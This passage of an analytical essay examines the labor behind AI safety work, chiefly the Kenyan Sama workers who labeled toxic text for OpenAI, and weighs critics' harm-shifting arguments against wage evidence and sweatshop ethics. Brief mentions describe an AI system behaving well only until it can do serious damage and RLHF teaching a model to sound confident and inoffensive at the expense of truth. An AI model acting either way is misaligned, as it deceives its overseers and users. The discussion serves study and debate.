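Gebru and Torres published the wider criticism in a 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle". The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, among them transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which judges actions mainly by their effects on the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the race to build AGI. In their abstract, reproduced in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they accuse the AGI movement of using the language of safety "to evade accountability". According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, harm to workers is one of several examples in the paper. Gebru and Torres object more generally that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything.

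Two critical books followed in 2025. The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, wrote *The AI Con*, which mainly attacks exaggerated claims about AI. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Taking on the AI Con*, Bender said that companies market AI as fully automated when people always do some of the work, and that laws protecting workers and their right to organize are an important kind of AI regulation. Much of what Bender and Hanna say about data labor is unrelated to safety methods. For instance, an episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, covers an investigation into whether East African gig workers for the labeling company Appen were unknowingly working for the US military.

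According to *The True Threat of OpenAI*, Deck's (2025) review of *Empire of AI*, Hao treats Okinyi's work as a consequence of OpenAI's pursuit of scale, which led the company to train its models on as much of the internet as it could get.

Academic critics of RLHF have written less about labor. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) mostly argue that the technique cannot capture human values or make a general-purpose model safe. They note briefly that necessity drives labelers into precarious and often exploitative work, and that underpaid crowdworkers may have a chatbot do the rating for them. They use both remarks to question the quality of the labels. They argue that a worker who needs the job will tend to give the ratings that a Western employer seems to want.

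*Who Sees the Dark for AI?* (May 2026) gives the clearest statement of the harm-shifting argument. It begins with a chatbot's polite refusal and works back to the people who labeled the examples behind it. It argues that this kind of safety rests on a "hidden bargain" that removes harm from the user's view by moving it into training and moderation work. The essay proposes that developers document labor risk as carefully as model risk. Developers already publish dataset cards and model cards, which describe where data came from and how a model might fail. Under the proposal, these cards would also record who reviewed dangerous material, what warning they had, how long their exposure lasted, whether they could refuse or rotate out, and what care they could get after the contract ended.

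### Four arguments that need different evidence

| Argument | Claim | Example | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm shifting | A safety method protects users by exposing low-paid workers to the harm instead | *Who Sees the Dark for AI?* | Methods that need little exposure, or workers with good pay and protection |
| Hypocrisy | Companies that promise to protect humanity mistreat their own workers | Gebru at the Truthdig event | Good treatment of workers by those companies |
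| Distraction | Talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms | Williams and colleagues | Signs that interest in catastrophe does not reduce interest in labor |
| Uncurated data | Training on unsorted web text creates the need for filtering | Hao, as described by Deck | Signs that developers would need the same filters with carefully chosen data |

The hypocrisy argument fits OpenAI's conduct reasonably well, but it has little bearing on AI risk, since a company can underpay its labelers and still be right that advanced AI might escape human control. It also doesn't apply to safety researchers at nonprofits who have never hired a labeler. The argument is more relevant to whether the public should trust OpenAI, which asks people to rely on its care with a technology it calls dangerous. OpenAI told reporters that it had not known how little of its fee reached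 the labelers. If that is true, the company did not check on people whom its own project put at risk.

Torres and Gebru add the explanation that longtermists can dismiss such suffering as minor if it helps bring about a vast future. Torres quoted Bostrom's description of the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples". Someone might draw that conclusion from longtermism, but this isn't evidence of how anyone at OpenAI or Sama set wages. Sama's Facebook moderators had similar complaints about pay and trauma, and their work removing violent videos had nothing to do with building AGI. Cheap labor and a long chain of contractors seem to explain both cases well enough.

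Critics who make the distraction argument often cite labor as the neglected harm. The writer Molly White, quoted in *Effective obfuscation*, says that talk of AI doom or utopia distracts people from issues such as "ghost labor", and that this is no coincidence. The Kenyan reports show that the harm exists, but not that interest in catastrophe caused anyone to ignore it, let alone that anyone intended this. Williams and colleagues also relied on the judgment that superintelligent machines were far from reality. AI progress since 2022 has made that judgment much harder to defend, though their complaint about the treatment of workers does not depend on it.

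There is also some tension between the criticism that AI safety distracts from present harms and the criticism that it shifts harm onto workers. The labelers at Sama were helping to block sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, which are present harms rather than a hypothetical catastrophe. A critic can consistently hold both that catastrophe gets too much attention and that filtering hurts workers, but the Sama project is an example only of the second.

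#### Whether web scraping creates the need for labelers

According to Hao, OpenAI found that its models improved predictably with more data, so it gathered as much of the web as it could and put less effort into choosing good text. The models learned from abusive text and could reproduce it, so OpenAI needed a filter and labelers to train it. The chief executive of Appen told Hao that because the inputs to generative AI are everything humanity has written, "you need to control the outputs."

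Concern about web text predates the reports on labelers, and at first it was mostly about bias. According to Rolling Stone India, Gebru and her colleagues worried about models trained on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit because women and girls made up less than 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors and men made up 67 percent of Reddit's users. DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day*, a page about events marking the 2021 paper, later listed "exploited workers filtering hateful content" among the harms that had followed.

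However, a developer that tries to clean web text before training has the same problem, because a classifier can filter out abusive passages only after people have labeled examples to train it.

Critics reasonably reply that a developer can pick good sources instead of removing bad ones. Gebru's example in Wired was Te Hiku Media, which built language technology for te reo Māori under a license designed to benefit Māori first. Hao favors smaller models made for particular tasks, as do Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues. A transcription tool trained on chosen recordings would probably need far less filtering than a chatbot trained on the web, but it would also do far less. A general chatbot trained only on harmless text would still receive abusive requests, so choosing data carefully would reduce the need for filters but not eliminate it.

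### The harm-shifting argument, premise by premise

Critics seldom set the harm-shifting argument out in steps. It can be written as five premises:

1. The safety method needs people to read or watch harmful material.
2. This exposure injures them.
3. They have no real choice about the work, or do not receive fair pay for it.
4. The benefit goes mainly to other people.
5. The developer could have avoided the harm.

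If all five are true, the developer has wronged the workers, however useful the method is.

#### Premise 1: the method needs human exposure

Developers still rely on people for much of what they call safety. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) lists safety classifiers, evaluation benchmarks and red teaming as work that depends on human judgment. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Darling, I don’t have a dream job. I don’t dream of labour* draws a similar lesson from a workshop in Nairobi, where participants imagined an ideal form of AI safety and then listed what it would require. It argues that the exercise dispels the idea that digital progress frees anyone from labor.

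But a good deal of human feedback involves nothing disturbing. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) reports in its ethics statement that contractors did extremely monotonous work for several hours each, and that some had mild motion sickness when the interface lagged. InstructGPT's labelers mostly read ordinary requests. Developers can also have a model produce some of the examples. *SURE* (2026) describes a safety dataset with Korean-language questions on subjects such as suicide. The researchers used language models to generate a portion of it to limit direct exposure, but they still hired crowdworkers for the rest and acknowledge that the work can be distressing.

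The premise is true of toxicity classifiers and much red teaming, but false of many other projects called safety. The amount of exposure a classifier requires should also fall as models get better at writing and sorting examples.

#### Premise 2: exposure injures

*Who Sees the Dark for AI?* describes PTSD, panic, disturbed sleep and substance use as "predictable injuries" of this work. The evidence on people who label text does not support a claim this strong, since nobody knows what share of them becomes ill.

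The argument can hold even if the rate of injury is unknown. An employer with good reason to expect that a job will injure some of its staff has a duty to protect them, and the companies here had such a reason. Sama arranged counselors, and OpenAI believed that the labelers' exposure was capped and that they could opt out, precautions that would make no sense if the companies had thought the work harmless.

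The essay also suggests how the injury happens. A worker may be able to bear one disturbing passage, but the job involves reading hundreds a day. The worker has to stay sensitive enough to recognize abuse and detached enough to go on to the next item, and must decide quickly whether a passage is hateful or merely offensive while the employer measures speed and agreement. The essay does not measure how much these pressures add to the injury, but if its explanation is right, some of the injury comes from quotas and management. Williams and colleagues give an extreme example from Sama's work for Meta, where software checked that moderators decided about violence in a video within 50 seconds, however long or disturbing the video was.

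#### Premise 3: the workers lack real choice or fair pay

Defenders of the industry can point out that people took these jobs because their alternatives were worse. Sama's staff objected when managers ended the work for OpenAI. Two months after the TIME investigation, *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) concluded that RLHF might be good for the workforce on balance.

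However, a job can leave workers better off and still be unfair if the employer uses their lack of options to pay them much less than it easily could. The Sama contract is a strong example, since better pay would have cost OpenAI very little. Poor warnings and the risk of losing income also limited the labelers' choice. Williams and colleagues want more employers to hire refugees and other people with few options, but with protections.

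The premise that poverty left labelers without other options does not fit every labeler. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that half of OpenAI's labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while Anthropic's were largely white. Nationality and ethnicity are unreliable measures of poverty, but these figures and Anthropic's recruitment of graduates in the United States suggest that some labelers had other options.

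OpenAI told AFP that it has strict rules for its subcontractors on fair pay, safety and workers' rights, and that it acts when subcontractors break them. In the same report, the sociologist Antonio Casilli said that most labelers still have no employee protections and called them a "digital underclass". Both statements could be accurate, because a contractor can follow a client's pay rules and still hire people as freelancers.

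#### Premise 4: the benefit goes to others

Labelers get some benefit from a cleaner internet, but the users and owners of ChatGPT gained far more from the work at Sama. This unequal benefit alone does not make the arrangement wrong. Firefighters and sewage workers also take risks for other people, and most people accept this if the workers know the risks and have decent pay and equipment. Premise 4 therefore adds to the complaint only if premise 3 is true.

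The word "shifting" can also mislead, because it suggests that the total amount of harm stays the same. A classifier can reuse one person's label many times. Suppose ten workers read 50,000 abusive passages between them, and the resulting filter spares a million users one such passage each. The number of readings falls by 95 percent, from 1,000,000 to 50,000. But each worker has read 5,000 passages, while no user would have read more than one.

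Whether this is an improvement depends partly on how harm grows with exposure. If 5,000 passages do far more than 5,000 times the damage of one, the filter might increase the total harm. The answer also depends on whether small benefits to many people can justify a serious injury to a few. At the Truthdig event, Torres described a thought experiment by Yudkowsky in which someone must choose between 50 years of torture for one person and an eyelash in the eye for an unimaginably large number of people. According to Torres, Yudkowsky reasoned that the torture is the better choice. Torres considered this reasoning a sign of what is wrong with the movement's moral thinking.

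People who disagree about the eyelashes can still agree that the harm to the ten labelers should be reduced if that can be done cheaply without weakening the filter. Even someone who simply adds up harms and benefits should want this.

#### Premise 5: the harm was avoidable

OpenAI could have made several changes without giving up the classifier. *Who Sees the Dark for AI?* lists informed consent, a real right to refuse, exposure limits, rotation, realistic quotas, supervisors trained in trauma, living wages, collective bargaining, and care that continues after the contract ends. According to the essay, counseling after a shift is far from enough because the next shift brings the same exposure. Nobody has shown that these measures together prevent PTSD, but lower quotas and rotation would at least have reduced how much each person read.

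OpenAI could perhaps also have changed the material. Deck reports that Okinyi read text written by language models, including the most extreme outputs OpenAI's researchers could obtain. A filter must recognize extreme material, but it might have learned to from fewer extreme examples, or from milder ones. OpenAI would have had to test this, and a filter that missed descriptions of child abuse would also have done harm.

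Releasing a general chatbot with a working filter in 2022 probably required exposing some workers to harmful text, because models were worse at labeling then and developers needed human labels to check them. Gebru and Torres would answer that nobody had to release a general chatbot, so all of the harm was avoidable in that sense. That is much harder to prove than the claim about quotas and wages, because it requires showing that the world would be better off without the product. The treatment of a few dozen labelers is not enough evidence for that on its own.

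### Whether the argument condemns the method or the terms of work

Two hypothetical cases help show what the argument condemns. Suppose OpenAI had used the same classifier and the same kind of passages, but the labelers had known what they would be reading, earned a good wage, read for two hours a day and been able to move to other work without losing pay. Premise 3 would then be false and little of premise 5 would remain. Some labelers might still have had nightmares, as some nurses and detectives do, but few critics would call the method itself unjust. If Sama had instead paid $1.32 an hour for labeling street scenes, the wage would have been just as unfair, but no safety method would have moved harm from users to workers.

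The version of the argument that the evidence supports is therefore mainly an objection to the terms of work. Most critics' practical demands fit this reading. Kauffman and Hanna, in *Turkopticon and The Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute Applaud Congressional Letter*, welcome a letter in which two members of Congress demanded answers from Amazon, Google, OpenAI and others about data workers' conditions. Their complaints concern low wages, missing benefits, constant surveillance and wage theft. AFP reports that the Data Labelers Association in Kenya wants a code of conduct that includes an employment contract with "equitable pay". *Who Sees the Dark for AI?* states that its aim is not to make AI less safe.

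Others hope that better conditions will also restrain the technology. Gebru wrote in a social media post that data workers are organizing both to improve their conditions and to curb harmful AI systems. Williams and colleagues had predicted that companies could not spread harmful technology as quickly if they were unable to exploit workers, because the market calculations would change. The Sama contract gives little support to this prediction, since doubling the labelers' pay would hardly have delayed ChatGPT. Strong unions might slow companies in other ways, for example by refusing certain projects. But Hanna told Hendrix that organizing data workers across borders is very hard because conditions differ so much between countries.

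Documenting labor risk, as the May 2026 essay proposes, would help mainly by making it harder for developers to claim they did not know about it. *SURE*, published four months after the essay, shows how much documentation is still missing. Its researchers report in their ethics statement that they asked a data construction company to warn the crowdworkers about harmful content. They left the company to manage information about the workers' characteristics and did not require it to share that information. The statement does not include the workers' pay, their hours of exposure or any right to refuse. A labor card like the one the essay describes would have required the researchers to find out these details.

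### Filters that the ethics camp also wanted

Researchers in the ethics camp were among those who asked for protection from toxic text. In her Wired essay, Gebru complains that language models produce large quantities of hateful text and disinformation and that companies are removing the few safety features they have. Williams and colleagues call content moderators essential workers, without whom social media would be unusable. Some of the measures these researchers want don't need labelers, such as a simple company rule against sharing realistic faces, but a hate speech filter depends on people who have read such material.

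If exposing workers to such text made a safety method unacceptable, these filters would be unacceptable too. A critic could avoid this conclusion by opposing general-purpose chatbots altogether, as Gebru and Torres do in effect. That answer works for ChatGPT but not for social media, where people post abusive material whether or not anyone trains a language model, and someone has to moderate it or train the software that does. It is more consistent to hold, as Williams and colleagues do about moderators, that the work is necessary and the workers deserve much better treatment. The same reasoning applies equally to the labelers who worked for OpenAI.

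The argument has limited force against the safety camp in particular. Its best-documented case is a filter against hate speech and sexual abuse, which people in both camps wanted, rather than RLHF, which is more closely tied to the safety camp's research.

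## How AI safety commentators answered

Few people in the AI safety camp answered the critics in public. The reactions that mention labelers are two threads on a forum for effective altruists, one newsletter item and one later proposal, written by fewer than a dozen people in total. Long replies from the camp's best-known writers are hard to find. This sample is too small to show what the camp as a whole thinks, but it contains several distinct answers. One of them, that the pay was better than the local alternatives, can be tested against good evidence.

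### Two exchanges in January 2023

Soon after the TIME investigation, a member of the main forum for effective altruists posted a short, angry reaction, calling the story sickening and saying that OpenAI should have known better. The member argued that poor people needed good pay for the work they already did more than they needed donations. Effective altruist organizations, the post proposed, should hire people in developing countries, pay them well, and perhaps set up a service to make such hiring easier.

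Other members voted the post down to minus 23. One commenter was glad to learn about the Kenyan labelers but blamed the title for the downvotes and suggested a neutral one about OpenAI coming under fire. Another thought the title was true and asked whether readers disliked its generalization or whether the forum leaned vaguely toward capitalism. The same person, viewing the matter from Uganda, considered $2 an hour a pretty good wage for this kind of work in Kenya.

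The author replied that $2 an hour was better than nothing, but that the work was turning workers into mental health patients in a country where they could not get good support. The author thought that probably no country could support such workers properly, and that nobody should export the problem to people who have to take any job they can get. The author found the post unprofessional and lacking in nuance, and withdrew it.

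The score is weak evidence that effective altruists did not care about labelers. Votes from established members count for more on this forum, so a few people could have produced the score, and they may have disliked only the tone. None of the commenters defended what had happened at Sama. Still, the thread had raised two questions that needed evidence, one about wages and one about care, and it ended after six comments, most of them at least partly about the title.

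In the same month, an AI safety newsletter on LessWrong summarized the TIME investigation in one sentence, saying that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to identify toxic text, and that this seemed to be more than the Nairobi average of $0.50 an hour. A reader objected that this was not a faithful summary, because many of the workers had reported significant trauma. The reader argued that paying above the market rate did not excuse OpenAI, because an employer should meet an acceptable standard, not just leave people somewhat better off than before.

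The newsletter's author thanked the reader, looked into the matter and rewrote the item. The new version reported trauma, union breaking and false hiring promises, called the case "a serious issue", and moved the $0.50 average into parentheses.

The first version had left out the harm to the labelers. The author corrected this quickly and generously, but also attributed to them some of the grievances of Sama's Facebook moderators. The claims about union breaking and false promises are not in Perrigo's article on the OpenAI project. They seem to come from what the author had been reading about the moderators' lawsuit.

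### Gebru's critics and a plan to reach labelers

The other forum thread began two months earlier, when someone reposted Gebru's Wired essay on effective altruism. The poster wanted a database of misinformation about the movement in major news outlets. One commenter called this a waste of valuable time, since careful readers would not believe "bad-faith hit-pieces" anyway. The commenter who listed exploited data labor among the problems to work on disagreed with Gebru's claim that investors had captured effective altruism, but argued that the best way to disprove it would be to address the harms she described. This commenter would not have missed large language models if companies had withdrawn them from the public and kept them for research.

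The two dismissive contributors were defending their movement's reputation. Neither discussed labor, which Gebru's essay does not mention either. Such defensiveness could keep a labor complaint from being heard if the complaint reaches people as part of an attack on effective altruism, but one thread is not enough to show that this happened.

A later post on the forum focused on labelers for a different reason. Its author imagined a worker comparing a cautious answer with a technically detailed one, both responding to a novelist's question about how a virus might spread through air conditioning. Guidelines cannot foresee every case, so her choice helps teach the model how careful to be with dangerous knowledge. The author concluded that safety advocates should try to influence labelers through advertisements on the websites they visit and short guides about the effects of their decisions.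 The post received three points and no comments.

The proposal relies on labelers' real influence over how a model behaves, which critics also stress. But it offers labelers only instruction and does not discuss their pay, their contracts or how the reading affects them. The proposal also has a practical problem that a look at working conditions would have revealed. Outsourcing firms check labels against the client's rules, and at Sama accuracy affected commission, so a labeler who followed an outside group's advice over the client's instructions could lose money.

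Much safety writing about RLHF similarly treats labelers as the source of a signal. A popular blog essay from December 2022, for instance, raised the concern that rewards from low-paid online workers would teach ChatGPT to sound confident and inoffensive at the expense of the truth. The essay did not discuss the workers' welfare, but it appeared before Perrigo's investigation, so the omission is weak evidence of indifference. It also urged people who want less racist AI now and people who fear that AI will kill them to work together, because companies could not control their models well enough to satisfy either group.

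### Answers other than pay

Most people who discussed the Kenyan labelers directly said the critics were at least partly right. The newsletter's author did so after a correction, and the withdrawn post's author did so from the start. Even the commenter who liked the wage called the issue important. Nobody in these exchanges claimed the labelers were unharmed.

A second possible answer is that the work prevents more harm than it causes. The fullest version came from outside the safety camp, in a 2023 commentary for the news site Gript by a young writer living in Kenya. He compared labeling to taking out the trash, and argued that any large model trained on the web will repeat toxic text unless people have first identified it. He saw no alternative short of stopping AI development, and no evidence that OpenAI had gone to Kenya to export harm. But he also wrote that employers should provide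 proper recruitment, training and therapy, and that somebody should have investigated the claim that Sama denied workers counseling. As he recognized, his argument justifies having labelers but not the way Sama and OpenAI treated them.

#### RLHF as product development

Some people in the safety camp answer that RLHF makes products better and that the safety work that matters is something else. This view would separate them from the labor problem altogether, but they did not develop it in reply to the labor reports. They were arguing about it among themselves in January 2023, when Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended his part in the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). His essay does not discuss labor conditions.

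He argues that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to do what they rate highly. He expects this to run into trouble when the consequences become too hard for people to judge, or when a system behaves well only until it can do serious damage. Proposed fixes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also require a system to learn from expensive human judgments. He says most researchers thought this was impractical before 2017, so someone had to make the basic version work first.

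Christiano also rejected the assumption that any progress in RLHF is progress in alignment. In his view, a project counts only if it addresses some important failure. The main objection he considered was that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF had little effect on profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

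A commenter found this hard to believe just after ChatGPT's success. The commenter thought that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that the release had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a chatbot anyone could easily try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good such models already were. He argued that careful imitation of good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

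If the commenter was right, RLHF workers were mainly helping to build a commercial product, and their employer can't excuse bad conditions by saying the work helps prevent catastrophe. Someone who fears advanced AI would then have another reason to object to the work, besides those the critics gave. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion from a more critical position, describing alignment in practice as the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". If Christiano was right, the labor contributed something to research on more serious risks, but companies didn't necessarily need so much of it, since by his account a cheaper method gave nearly the same product. That method also depends on people to write the good answers.

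The best-documented complaint concerns Sama, whose workers labeled text for a classifier, so a safety researcher who says that RLHF is not real safety work has not answered it. Christiano's history bears on how much human labor the research required. He had considered showing that RLHF could work by using feedback from a simple program instead of people. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, convinced him that real human feedback would be more persuasive.

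#### Larger stakes

Nobody in the January exchanges argued that a few dozen unhappy workers matter less than the survival of humanity, though critics often expect this answer from the safety camp. It would be a natural view for an effective altruist, because the movement ranks problems partly by how many people they affect, and the team at Sama had at most 51 members.

The argument works better for outsiders than for employers. A researcher with only one career can reasonably choose the problem that seems largest, just as a cancer doctor may ignore malaria. But an AI company that hires labelers is causing the problem and could reduce it without giving up other work. Doubling the pay of everyone on the OpenAI project would have cost about $60,000 at most, and spending that money on safety instead is unlikely to have prevented a global catastrophe.

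### Whether the pay beat local alternatives

The answer about pay is the easiest to check, but the result depends heavily on what the pay is compared with. Three figures are available besides the newsletter's average. Perrigo gives the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi when the labelers were working. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) reports what similar young people earned without Sama's help. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) reports what Sama considered a living wage. The table compares each figure with the $1.32 to $1.44 an hour that agents on the OpenAI project took home.

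| Benchmark | Amount | Agent on the OpenAI project |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi average, per the newsletter | $0.50 an hour | 2.6 to 2.9 times as much |
| Job seekers without Sama's help, from Atkin and colleagues' data | About $0.92 an hour | 43 to 57 percent more |
| Legal minimum for a Nairobi receptionist, per Perrigo | $1.52 an hour | 5 to 13 percent less |
| Sama's living wage for Kenya in 2022, per Muldoon and colleagues | 27,469 shillings a month | 24 percent less on basic salary, 8 percent more with the bonus for explicit material |

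The newsletter gave no source for $0.50, and the figure looks too low. Atkin and colleagues' control group consisted of young people, mostly from poor neighborhoods and with little formal work experience. They earned an average of 13,440 shillings a month and worked 27.3 hours a week, counting those without a job. At the exchange rate in Perrigo's article, this gives:

13,440 shillings ÷ (27.3 hours × 52 ÷ 12) ≈ 114 shillings, or $0.92, an hour

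If this disadvantaged group made $0.92, the average for the whole city is very unlikely to have been $0.50. The group's earnings also date from about two years before the OpenAI project, and prices rose in between, so the gap between an agent's pay and the alternatives was probably smaller than the table shows.

Perrigo's benchmark, the minimum wage for a receptionist, supports the opposite conclusion. Agents earned less than that minimum, and so did the worst-paid workers on Sama's own figures, at $1.46 an hour. (The shortfall may have been a little smaller, because the agents' pay is given after tax and legal minimums normally apply before tax.) Yet Atkin and colleagues call Sama's pay generous, at about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. Their figure of $301 a month with benefits implies a minimum of about $120 a month, or 61 cents for each hour of a Sama schedule.

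Both comparisons can be correct because Kenya has no universal minimum wage. The lower figure is presumably a rate for unskilled work. Labelers needed good English and had to decide, for example, whether a story that begins with a rape still counts as sexual violence if the victim later seems willing. That seems closer to office work than to unskilled labor, so the receptionist's wage is the better comparison for judging whether the job paid fairly for the skills it required. Whether the job left workers better off depends on what they would otherwise have earned.

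Gript's commentator thought the pay could support an individual or even a young family in Kenya, and he had seen people get by on far less. But he assumed the lowest earner took home just under 40,000 shillings a month, when an agent's salary and bonus actually came to about 30,000.

#### The trial of Sama's training and jobs

The strongest evidence for the answer about pay is a randomized trial, because it shows what happened to similar people who did not get a chance at a job. Atkin and colleagues worked with Sama to divide 1,115 applicants to its training program into three groups by lottery. 281 people got nothing, 286 got a ten-day course in digital skills, and 548 got the course and a referral for a job at Sama. Surveyors telephoned everyone about 16 months later and again after about two and a half years, reaching roughly 85 percent the second time.

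By the second survey, the group with referrals earned 4,973 shillings a month more than the control group, which got nothing, an increase of 37 percent. The increase was 60 percent for women and 26 percent for men. The course alone made no clear difference, and after 16 months the people who took only the course were if anything doing slightly worse, perhaps because they were holding out for technical jobs that never came. The referred group also had more savings and relied less on money from relatives. When COVID-19 restrictions began in March 2020, the control group's income fell sharply, while Sama's employees could work from home.

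Only half of the referred group ever worked at Sama. If referrals raised earnings only through those jobs, the people who got them gained about twice the group's average, or close to 10,000 shillings a month. Much of the gain came from extra hours of work. These rose by 22 percent in the referred group, so average earnings per hour rose by only about 12 percent. For a young person in Nairobi, Sama's main attraction was probably a full week of paid work, more than the hourly rate.

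The newsletter's author had looked at an earlier report on the trial and thought the effects were weaker than the researchers made them sound. The criticism has some merit, because the referred group's lead over those who got only the course was less certain than its lead over the control group. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100. But an effect of 37 percent is large for a jobs program, and the people who got referrals also rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

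That ladder is the main weakness of the trial as evidence about OpenAI's labelers. Atkin and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years, but did not report on nightmares, depression or PTSD. They also finished before the OpenAI project began, and describe Sama's work as tasks such as tagging images and classifying data for clients like Google and Walmart. The trial shows that an ordinary job at Sama made poor young people better off, but it can't show the same for a job reading about child abuse, because the harm from the reading might have outweighed the income.

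#### The Oxford fieldwork at Sama's centers

Muldoon and colleagues, from Oxford and Essex, visited three Sama centers in Kenya and Uganda in April and May 2023, just after the company stopped working with sensitive content. They interviewed 46 workers and managers. Sama had volunteered for the study and arranged most of the interviews, which probably favored satisfied staff, but the researchers also found current and former workers independently, including some who had lost their jobs. Managers said Sama paid 10 to 15 percent more than similar outsourcing firms, and people who had worked elsewhere agreed that it was one of the better employers. Some workers had paid off debts or gone back to study.

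Sama did not always pay the living wage it advertised. Its staff had calculated a living wage of 27,469 shillings a month for Kenya in 2022. One worker's payslip showed a basic salary of 23,805 shillings, and another worker said that newcomers started on 20,000. A senior manager replied that everyone reached the benchmark when bonuses and benefits were included.

By the same calculation, an agent's basic salary on the OpenAI project was well below the living wage, and only the monthly bonus for explicit material raised it to just above. Part of the apparent compensation for reading about rape and murder therefore only brought the labelers up to what Sama considered a living wage. When the project ended, most of them moved to work without the bonus and presumably fell below that wage again.

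Hourly wages also don't reflect how irregular the income was. Managers said most contracts lasted a year, but most workers told the researchers theirs lasted one or three months, and some had one-week contracts. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench" without pay, sometimes for months. An agent on $240 a month who spent three months of the year on the bench would average $180, below the living wage of about $200. Some people also worked unpaid hours to meet their targets. Adding an unpaid six-hour Saturday shift to 45 paid hours cuts the hourly rate by about 12 percent.

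Workers' fear of losing their jobs made other abuses easier. Interviewees described managers demanding sex in exchange for a job and benching pregnant women shortly before their due dates to avoid paying maternity leave. After the researchers presented their findings, Sama raised basic pay to the living wage, extended its standard contract to 12 months and promised to end unpaid overtime. These changes came too late to help the OpenAI labelers, but they suggest a firm in this market could improve conditions more than its defenders might have guessed.

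The pay answer is probably right that Sama was better than the alternatives for most of the young people it hired. But the newsletter's figure exaggerated the advantage, which was smallest for people who spent long periods without project work.

### Whether a deal that helps both sides can be exploitative

The reader who corrected the newsletter thought that a job can be better than the alternatives and still be unacceptable. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly over sweatshops, which are factories in poor countries with low pay and hard or dangerous conditions. People often line up for these jobs, and if the workers and the company both gain, it isn't obvious that anyone has done anything wrong.

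Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative. Suppose a driver finds a lost walker dying of thirst in the desert and offers a ride to town in return for the walker's house. The walker gains enormously by accepting, but most people would still say the driver has done wrong by using the walker's desperation to get a price nobody would otherwise pay. Wertheimer proposed that a fair price is the one well-informed people would agree on in a competitive market, where neither side can take special advantage of the other.

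Sama does fairly well on the price part of this test, because it seems to have paid more than its competitors. But where work is scarce, a wage could pass Wertheimer's test and still leave a family poor. Managers told Muldoon and colleagues that the company might have 40,000 applicants at any time for an East African workforce of 2,000 to 4,000, so competition among employers would not push wages up very far. Sama does worse on the condition that people be well informed, since labelers complained that nobody had adequately warned them about the material.

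#### The case for leaving workers to choose

Matt Zwolinski defended sweatshops in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), mainly by appealing to the workers' own choice. He argued that a person who takes a sweatshop job usually prefers it to the alternatives. Poverty limits that choice but also makes it more important, because taking away the best of several bad options leaves the person worse off. Outsiders who boycott or ban such jobs may therefore hurt the people they mean to help. The end of the OpenAI project is a fair example, since bad publicity may have helped to stop it and workers lost income.

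Defenders also ask why a company that gives poor people some benefit should be worse than a company that gives them none. If OpenAI had hired all its labelers in California, nobody would have accused it of exploiting Kenyans, but the people in Nairobi would have had less money. This objection relies on what philosophers call the nonworseness claim, which holds that if it is permissible not to deal with someone at all, then a deal that benefits both sides, and that both accept, can't be worse than no deal.

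#### The case that employers owe more

Critics of sweatshops usually reject the nonworseness claim. People can take on duties by entering a relationship they were free to avoid. Nobody has to become a parent, but a parent who half-feeds a child can't reply that the child would otherwise not exist. Jeremy Snyder applied a similar idea to employers in *Needs Exploitation* (2008). Everyone has a general duty to help people in need, with considerable freedom to choose whom to help. Once a company depends on particular people for much of their working day, the duty becomes more specific, and the company must give up as much of its gain as it reasonably can until those people have a decent minimum.

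In *Sweatshops and Respect for Persons* (2003), Denis Arnold and Norman Bowie derived companies' duties from Kant's principle that people must never treat others merely as tools. Companies must obey local labor law, refrain from coercion, provide safe conditions and pay a living wage. Arnold and Bowie extended these duties to a company's contractors, because a large buyer can set their terms. On this view, OpenAI shares responsibility with Sama for how the agents were treated. The agents' basic pay fell below a living wage, although their total pay narrowly reached it. Whether their conditions were safe depends on disputed facts about quotas, counseling and limits on exposure.

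Defenders of sweatshops reply that if a law or a campaign forces wages up, a factory may hire fewer people or move, which hurts the workers who lose their jobs. This is a good reply where margins are thin. It is much weaker for OpenAI, which could have doubled the labelers' pay at little cost and would hardly have abandoned a filter it needed over the extra expense. It is stronger for an outsourcing firm that competes on price for a large image-labeling contract, because that firm could more easily lose the work.

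#### Whether these jobs lead anywhere

Bad jobs are not always the first step out of poverty that defenders of sweatshops often describe. Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2018) ran an experiment in Ethiopia with young job applicants, most of them women. They offered some a factory job and others a $300 grant with business training. After a year, the people with grants were earning a third more than a control group, while the job offers had made people only somewhat more likely to be working in industry. An outsider with a little money could therefore help these applicants more with a grant than with a factory job. The results from Sama are more favorable to employers, since referrals there did raise earnings. The Ethiopian grants were only a little more than an OpenAI agent's salary and bonus for one month.

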